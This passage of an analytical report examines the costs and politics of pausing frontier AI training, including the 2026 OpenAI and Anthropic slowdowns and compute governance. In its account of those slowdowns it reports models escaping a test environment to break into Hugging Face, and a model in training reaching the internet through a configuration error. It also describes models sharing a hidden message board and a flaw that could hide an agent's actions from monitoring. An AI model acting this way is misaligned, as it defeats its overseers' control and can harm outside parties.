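| 2% | +5.5 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| 5% | +1.1 | −3.2 | −7.4 |
| 10% | −6.3 | −10.5 | −14.7 |

The cost also depends on how quickly customers return. If the lost business came back at 5 per cent a month instead of all at once, the developer in the example would be $4.2 billion worse off instead of $1 billion better off. The cost would be larger in a fast-growing market, where the developer would miss out on new customers as well as losing old ones.

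A developer that paused training would probably have enough chips to sell more to customers. According to Tom's Hardware, at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute served paying customers in the first half of 2026. To sell a fifth more, Anthropic would need about 5 per cent of all its compute, or 8 per cent of what it used for training, research and internal work. Pausing only final training runs might free that much, if Anthropic divides its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024. Pausing experiments as well would free far more chips than most developers could find customers for.

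An estimate attributed to Meritz Securities, a South Korean brokerage, suggests that 20 per cent is a reasonable figure. It says OpenAI gave up at least $1.21 billion in sales by training GPT-6 Astra for about ten weeks. That is 23 per cent of ten weeks' revenue at OpenAI's second-quarter rate, or 13 per cent at the lower of its September run rates.

Forgone sales are separate from the cost of running the chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that running the chips for that training run cost $500 million to $1 billion, based on 100,000 chips used for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour. A pause wouldn't save much of this money if OpenAI had to pay for the chips anyway. It would free the chips for other uses, but that would be worth nothing if no customers were waiting to use them.

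Evidence is mixed on whether customers are waiting for more capacity. In September, OpenAI said it needed more compute before it could offer Astra widely, according to the Financial Times, as relayed by Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*. By the end of November, OpenAI's run rate had been flat for two months because consumers and businesses had increased their spending less than it expected. A developer short of compute, as OpenAI was in September, could have sold extra capacity, but one whose sales had stalled might have needed to cut prices to do so.

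Anthropic could also save money by using spare chips in place of expensive short-term compute, on which it spent $5 billion in the third quarter. If a pause let it cut that spending by 25% for six months, it would save $2.5 billion without finding any new customers.

Nobody has measured how much a developer would lose to rivals for each month of delay. Anthropic's dependence on recent models shows that its customers switch quickly to newer ones, but not how many would leave if it offered nothing new. OpenAI's recent experience suggests that not every new model brings in money. 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI營收傳落後目標近兩成* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20 per cent below plan, partly because of a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2. OpenAI might have lost very little by postponing that model for a few months.

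### Why rivals make caution expensive

The losses in the example come almost entirely from competition. If every frontier developer paused at once, competition would come mainly from open models, and the monthly loss could be small.

Anthropic cites competition as its reason for refusing to pause alone. In February 2026 it removed a promise to pause from its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. In June the company wrote that it would pause only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

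*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

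Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The runner-up's expected payoff from doing so is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It therefore holds back only if s is no higher than Δ ÷ e, and the leader can safely go up to that level:

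s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, unless its rivals don't much mind losing. More teams make this worse by shrinking the typical lead. If capabilities are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams but only a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell exactly how much safety it has to give up to win.

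That finding isn't an argument against checking whether rivals have paused. The information in the model is about how capable each team is, and no team can make its own caution depend on proof of another's. A verified agreement would make that possible, so it would create a different game from the one modelled.

The real industry also differs from the model in ways that make caution less of a disadvantage. Developers release many AI models, so a company that falls behind with one can win back customers with the next. Several companies earn large revenues at the same time. In the model, an unsafe team suffers only if its AI causes a disaster, whereas a real developer can lose customers after a much smaller accident.

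Anthropic could bear the expense of its own caution and still suffer from a rival's accident, a problem that the model includes only in its most extreme form. In its risk factors, Anthropic warns that other developers may not take similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It adds that a serious accident involving anyone's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

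The same risk factors include the possibility that progress will outrun Anthropic's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, which would harm its business. So racing has a commercial cost too. But a company that pauses bears the cost itself within months, while the harm from an accident is uncertain and falls partly on others.

### Do past investments lock developers in?

Economists and historians have several theories about why societies find it hard to change course after investing in a technology. These theories fit some parts of the AI industry much better than others.

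The economist Brian Arthur studied how one technology can drive out another in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10, and each earlier buyer makes a technology worth one point more to the next. The early lead depends on who happens to arrive first. Once A leads by more than 10 users, buyers who naturally prefer B also choose A, so everyone buys A from then on, even if B is the better technology.

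Arthur's theory explains which technology wins, so it explains little about how fast anyone must improve that technology. It could help explain why developers stay with large neural networks, since the chips, software and skills all suit those networks. An industry locked into neural networks could still train new ones half as often.

His theory also suggests that Anthropic lacks lock-in on the customers' side. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, and switching models is fairly easy. If they were locked in, Anthropic could pause without losing many of them. Because Anthropic is committed to its suppliers for years, a pause is more expensive than it would be if its customers were locked in too.

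The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a large system of machines, organisations and skilled people tends to keep going in the same direction. One of his examples, in *Technological Momentum in History* (1969), was the German chemical company BASF. It had built high-pressure plants to make ammonia, and greatly expanded production during the First World War. After the war, its engineers looked for other products they could make with the same methods, and developed synthetic methanol and then petrol from coal.

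Momentum describes AI developers better than lock-in does. They have chips on order through the next decade and thousands of employees whose careers depend on building better models. These employees are likely to look for reasons to continue, and some might join a rival if their employer stopped. Yet the BASF case also shows that momentum can carry a company into a new line of work. BASF needed a use for its plants and skills, and ammonia was only one possibility.

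In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which engines and refineries had come to depend on before its dangers were widely accepted.

AI partly fits this pattern, because Anthropic has signed contracts that run to 2045 while nobody knows what models will be able to do in 2030. Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised decision-makers to prefer options they could reverse cheaply if they turned out to be wrong. The SpaceX contract is one such option, because Anthropic can leave it with 90 days' notice. Flexible capacity can cost more, as Anthropic found with its short-term compute in the third quarter, so a developer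 that wants to be able to slow down may have to pay for that ability in advance.

### Other uses for the chips

Even the firmest contracts require Anthropic to pay for compute but not to train new models with it. Anthropic can use the chips to run its existing models.

From late 2027, Anthropic would need about $139 billion a year in sales to cover its average contracted compute payments and its other costs at their current level. If it used all that compute to serve customers, it would need about $1.19 in sales per dollar of compute. In the first half of 2026 it made $6.84 in sales per dollar of serving costs, so this ratio could fall by about four-fifths and Anthropic would still cover its costs. But its total sales would have to rise about 70 per cent from October's run rate without a more capable model to attract customers.

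That might be possible if prices held, because many firms have barely started to use AI. But prices would probably fall before long, because open models would soon catch up. If Anthropic had to match the open models' discount of about 90 per cent, it would need to sell about 17 times as much as it did in October.

Renting out the unused chips would recover some of the cost, but how much depends on the type of chip. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that the Google-designed chips Broadcom supplies are harder to lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News. Broadcom has promised the lenders financing $63 billion of this equipment that, if Anthropic stops paying, it will cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt. If Anthropic owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom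 would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

A developer could also keep training during a pause without making its models more capable, by looking for cheaper ways to provide the abilities it already sells. Savings like those Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5 would help the developer compete with open models and keep its chips in use. They would also make the next, more capable model cheaper to build once the pause ended.

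## What happened when developers slowed down in 2026?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and urged governments to impose one if developers didn't agree to it quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. No leading developer stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

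In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed some of their work for safety reasons. Most of these slowdowns lasted a few weeks at most, and both companies could withstand them. But no developers have paused together, and none has stopped for as long as the 2023 letter proposed.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

After the letter, some developers promised to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and committed to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did.

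Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic cited the speed of its competitors and argued that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to a summary published by Fudan University, a report on pausing likewise argued that a company that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making AI development much safer overall. The report therefore proposed a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together and could check on one another.

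Semafor, a news outlet, reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead. This resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, often only a few months separate the leading American developers. If a few months don't count as a significant lead, Anthropic will rarely have one, which makes a pause unlikely.

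### The slowdowns of 2026

The table lists the main slowdowns. They differ in what the developer stopped, and only some of them interrupted training.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer |
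| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | From November to January at the earliest |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for its August slowdown. In July, its models had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already slowed Astra's development on 7 August and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security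 requirements. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety.

Anthropic's models had been involved in similar but less serious incidents. The company paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. A model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them inside the company. This interrupted the research loop, because its researchers lost their best AI assistants.

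The pause ended after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this publicly until 23 October. In the meantime, the company had used large amounts of compute to have AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining connection to outside services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed them and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

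OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

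OpenAI's last slowdown affected a single product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, so OpenAI cancelled the planned October release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI describes this as holding the model back until it could meet the company's safety standards. By that date, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already available.

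### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is the longest of the six, and the only one whose developer says it began without an incident or a warning from its own tests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to Mathur, the company had fixed more than 18,000 security problems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. That is about 2 per cent of its staff, but probably a larger share of those who build new models.

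Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei also said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

Six weeks is a short time even at the recent pace of progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained an average of a little over one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index every six weeks, about the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Amodei considers the delay substantial because Anthropic's rivals are so close behind. A company can lose its lead even if a delay sets its progress back only slightly.

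Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research that makes later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). UA.News reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow down a nuclear reactor.

The effect of the wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so if the new one would make research 20 per cent faster, they lose the equivalent of about three days of work. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days. The wait therefore has little effect while the research loop is weak, but slows research more as the loop strengthens. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60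 to 90 days for much more capable models, and he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Mowshowitz had taken Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone. That interpretation was too strong, because five weeks later Anthropic announced that it had delayed a model without asking its rivals to do the same. But Anthropic could end the delay whenever it liked and would probably stay close to the front, so it hasn't shown that it would give up its position for safety.

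### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). We can roughly estimate the cost in compute. OpenAI's plans for 2026 implied roughly $25 billion of compute for research and training, so 11 days' worth costs about $750 million, less than 1 per cent of the cash OpenAI held at the end of September. The true loss was smaller, because OpenAI used some of the chips to test its defences and the pause covered only its most capable models.

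Lost customers may have cost OpenAI more. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October, while OpenAI's stayed flat for two months. Some customers may have switched because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI's customers also responded coolly to GPT-6.2, which suggests that timing was not its only problem.

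The opposite happened after the August slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, soon after the slowdown ended, and use of Codex surged while Anthropic's growth slowed. If a few weeks' delay ruined a developer's sales, OpenAI should have suffered in both cases. Two pauses are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that customers care more about how good the next model is than whether it arrives a few weeks late.

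The possibility of a longer slowdown worried some customers even before Anthropic's delay. In September, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported concern among start-ups that use the two developers' models. A start-up may have designed a product expecting next year's model to do something that today's can't. If the new model comes late, the start-up still has to pay its staff while it waits.

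New safety checks could delay OpenAI more than either pause did. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November it required a safety review at each stage from research to public release, and it acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. If they added three weeks to each of four releases a year, and each release had to wait for the one before, the fourth would come 12 weeks late.

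### One late model or a slower industry?

Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier looked almost still in mid-August. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. As he acknowledged, AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down, so nothing prevented them from overtaking one another. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

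Delaying a model slows the industry only if other work stops too. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run but could still finish Astra. In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training, but its researchers continued with smaller projects. A developer can also use a delay to prepare for the next run so that it goes faster.

Orders for compute also continued. By 10 November, Anthropic's commitments to suppliers had grown by a further $5.5 billion, even though it had meant to start pre-training that month. A developer that expected to slow down for years would have had less reason to order more.

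The pauses were also too short to offset much of the acceleration in progress. OpenAI's two-week August halt and its September pause lasted 25 days combined. A developer that advanced at twice its old rate, as METR estimates Anthropic did, but made no progress for 25 days would still make 1.86 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

### Who wanted a slower pace?

In a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies had asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown, a more modest request than the immediate pause proposed in 2023. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how the debate changed after the Hugging Face attack. Investigators found that models OpenAI was training had had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack. Many people became more worried about how well developers supervised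 their models.

Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

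Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the developer kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei made clear he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

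Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known how to use the time. Models could not yet act on their own or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling more dangerous systems. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research, but a pause in 2023 would also have given the public more time to decide how to use AI, which Amodei himself says is a benefit of slowing down now.

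If safety research needs a year or two, the slowdowns of 2026 were far too short. OpenAI slowed down for 25 days and Anthropic for six weeks. Together that is just over two months, but even this total overstates the delay because the two companies slowed down at different times.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that developers should slow down and, like him, promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk also supported Amodei. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promises of access but says neither company has fully kept them, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Incomplete access weakens the plan, because outsiders can't confirm a slowdown if they can't see what a developer is training.

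Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He thinks companies can make such decisions one model at a time. That could work if each company bore all the harm from its own mistakes, but an accident with one developer's model can hurt people who never chose to use it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also rejects calls for a slowdown, though his company would probably sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

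By the end of November, the two leading developers agreed on the need for limits but wanted different ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would know this.

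On the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring those levels by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate perplexity differently, so they would first have to agree on a common method.

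### Do the developers have other reasons?

Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would help developers financially. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and investors can see a path to profit more easily if developers stop multiplying their spending.

His argument fits a long slowdown better than the short pauses of 2026. A developer that pauses for two weeks still has to pay for its chips. But if the whole industry slowed down for several years, each company could postpone training runs without losing customers to a rival. The cost of those runs might otherwise grow almost fourfold a year.

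OpenAI has a stronger financial motive to slow down than Anthropic, since its revenue is below plan and its commitments to suppliers are larger relative to its sales. But its September pause followed a specific security failure and, by the company's account, lasted only as long as the repairs. Anthropic had much less need to save money when it announced its delay, because it had just sold shares and had enough cash to cover years of contracted payments. A company that only wanted to cut costs would also have ordered less compute. Money may still help explain why both companies find a joint slowdown attractive, whatever they believe about the risks.

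Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay, according to UA.News. A brokerage's recommendation and Anthropic's addition to MSCI's share indexes, which many funds follow, also helped that day. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the six-week delay, but they evidently didn't consider it a disaster. They might react differently to a longer one, since UA.News cites a warning from Yahoo Finance that a delay beyond January could begin to affect the business in the second half of 2027.

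### Why nobody has tried a joint pause

The companies say they would find it easier to slow down together. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. It wants shared rules so that more cautious developers don't end up at a "competitive disadvantage" (Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

A joint pause would remove much of the commercial cost of stopping, but developers would have to do three things that the 2026 pauses did not require: agree on what to stop, let outsiders verify it, and keep the agreement even when one of them thought it could win by breaking it. In September, OpenAI could end its pause as soon as it was satisfied with its own repairs, whereas under a joint pause it might have to wait for a rival to finish.

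Antitrust law is another obstacle. A court might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal cartel, even if their motive was safety. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

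## Could governments slow the loop, and would they?

Governments could slow AI development by restricting chips, electricity, finance or training. The United States could do the most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are all American. As of December 2026, it has no plan to slow development. President Trump opposes anything that would hold American AI companies back, although most Americans think AI is developing too fast and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January want stricter rules.

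### Who gains from the expansion

Politicians are reluctant to restrain an industry that seems to be keeping the economy growing. NDTV Profit cites a Jefferies estimate that AI investment supplied about two-thirds of US economic growth in the year to September 2026, or 1.39 percentage points of the 2.1 per cent total.

The figure may be far too high, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import, which leaves GDP unchanged. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, computers and parts make up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and imports all the computers and parts, GDP rises by only about $25 million.

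NDTV Profit doesn't mention whether Jefferies subtracted imports. If Jefferies didn't, and three-quarters of the investment was spent on imported goods, AI contributed about 0.35 percentage points, or a sixth of the year's growth. The import share is probably lower, since companies also invest in software that Americans write.

The same correction greatly reduced estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025. Early calculations put it at 39 or even 92 per cent, but Goldman Sachs later put it at "basically zero", and Joseph Politano, an independent analyst, at 0.2 of 2.2 percentage points. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis stands by the 39 per cent figure she helped calculate, but thinks it is probably the maximum.

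Imports can also make AI's contribution to growth look smaller than it is. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and analysts cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant calculate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off that rate. But the same equipment had added to investment or to companies' stocks of goods, so counting only the additions or only the subtraction gives the wrong answer. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a repost of market commentary, lists 2.1 points from fixed investment, 1.6 from stocks of goods and minus 3.2 from trade.

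If American companies bought fewer chips, investment and imports would therefore fall together, and US growth would slow less than the Jefferies figure implies. Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, would lose more.

Falling share prices could hurt Americans more than falling chip orders would. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that richer households have been spending their gains from AI shares, citing as evidence that total wages rose only 0.6 per cent in a year after inflation. Pension funds own these shares too, so the boom also matters to people who never chose to invest in AI.

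The effect of a crash depends on its size. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. If American households had owned all of those shares and cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would have spent $30 billion less, about 0.1 per cent of GDP. A loss ten times as large would cut spending by about 1 per cent of GDP, enough to worry any government. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly to take Huang back, and it reinstated him 11 days after he left.

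The industry also lobbies for lighter rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard to override state AI laws. It claims this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

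Lobbyists haven't always succeeded. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the trade group had asked him to veto it. The White House has been more receptive. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. That month, after lobbying by Huang, the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

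Rivalry with China gives President Trump a further reason to reject limits. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him telling a summit in November that the United States opposes "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. A government worried about China may restrict China's access to chips and refuse to restrict its own companies, because both widen its lead. A wide lead would also make it safer for the United States to slow down, but Trump has not proposed using it that way.

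### Who wants a slower pace

In a September 2026 poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Neither result shows how much income or convenience people would give up for slower progress.

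Many voters have more immediate complaints about AI than the risk of losing control of it, such as higher electricity bills. If an electricity company spends $1 billion on power lines for new data centres, and regulators don't make the data centres pay, dividing the cost among a million households would charge each one $1,000, or $50 a year for 20 years before interest. AP notes that even the White House, in its proposals for AI legislation, asks Congress to prevent surging electricity costs.

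Other businesses lose out too. The National Memo reports that some companies can't find construction workers and that building other than data centres has shrunk since early 2025. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Workers who expect AI to replace them also have a reason to oppose it.

Security incidents have widened the opposition. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, is campaigning to halt all frontier development. More than two dozen members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, have joined a group on AI safety.

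These opponents don't all want the same thing. A family that objects to a data centre next door may be satisfied if the company builds it in another state, and a worker who fears for his job may care more about how employers use AI than how developers train it. Moving the data centre or changing how employers use AI wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the next model could escape human control.

The new Congress can pass laws only with Republican help while Trump is president. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republican senators would have to join them. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Some Republicans already support proposals to slow AI down, but probably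 not that many.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have taken several steps, but the binding ones don't directly limit how fast American companies can train better models.

| Measure | Binding? | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Nothing directly; six companies promise controls and audits |
| US-China dialogue on AI, announced in September 2026 | No | Nothing so far |
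| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Yes | Computing power for companies from China and other listed countries |
| Texas's pause on data-centre approvals | Yes | New data centres in one state |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, in force since August 2026 | Yes | The supply of models in the EU |

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Its title refers to "super intelligence", which is just Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies promise to monitor their models, assign a team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called this "morally binding", but the accord has no means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord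 accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The administration is more willing to punish misconduct than to prevent it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. The prospect of large damages could make developers more careful, but courts usually act only after someone has been harmed.

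China and the United States have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). Xi also called for joint work on AI's safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). None of this limits AI training, and disputes over chips continue (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

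The European Union has stronger legal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it and, if necessary, order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2.4 billion for a company earning Anthropic's October run rate. But an American developer could keep a model out of Europe and still train and use it at home.

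### Chips

A government that wanted to slow the loop could start with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, gives four reasons why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Inspectors can detect large data centres, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, anyone can count chips, and only a few companies can make them. A stolen algorithm, by contrast, is easy to copy any number of times.

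Governments could use this control to require cloud companies to report large training runs, or to keep an international register of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues also discuss limiting how many chips can connect to one another at high speed. Small groups of chips could still run models that answer customers' questions, but it would be hard to combine enough chips for a huge training run. Another proposal would require several parties to approve such a run before it could start.

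The most intrusive proposals are also the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing policies assume, without demonstrating, that hardware controls will work. Reporting rules could take effect within months, but new safety features would apply only to new chips unless engineers found a way to add them to the millions already running.

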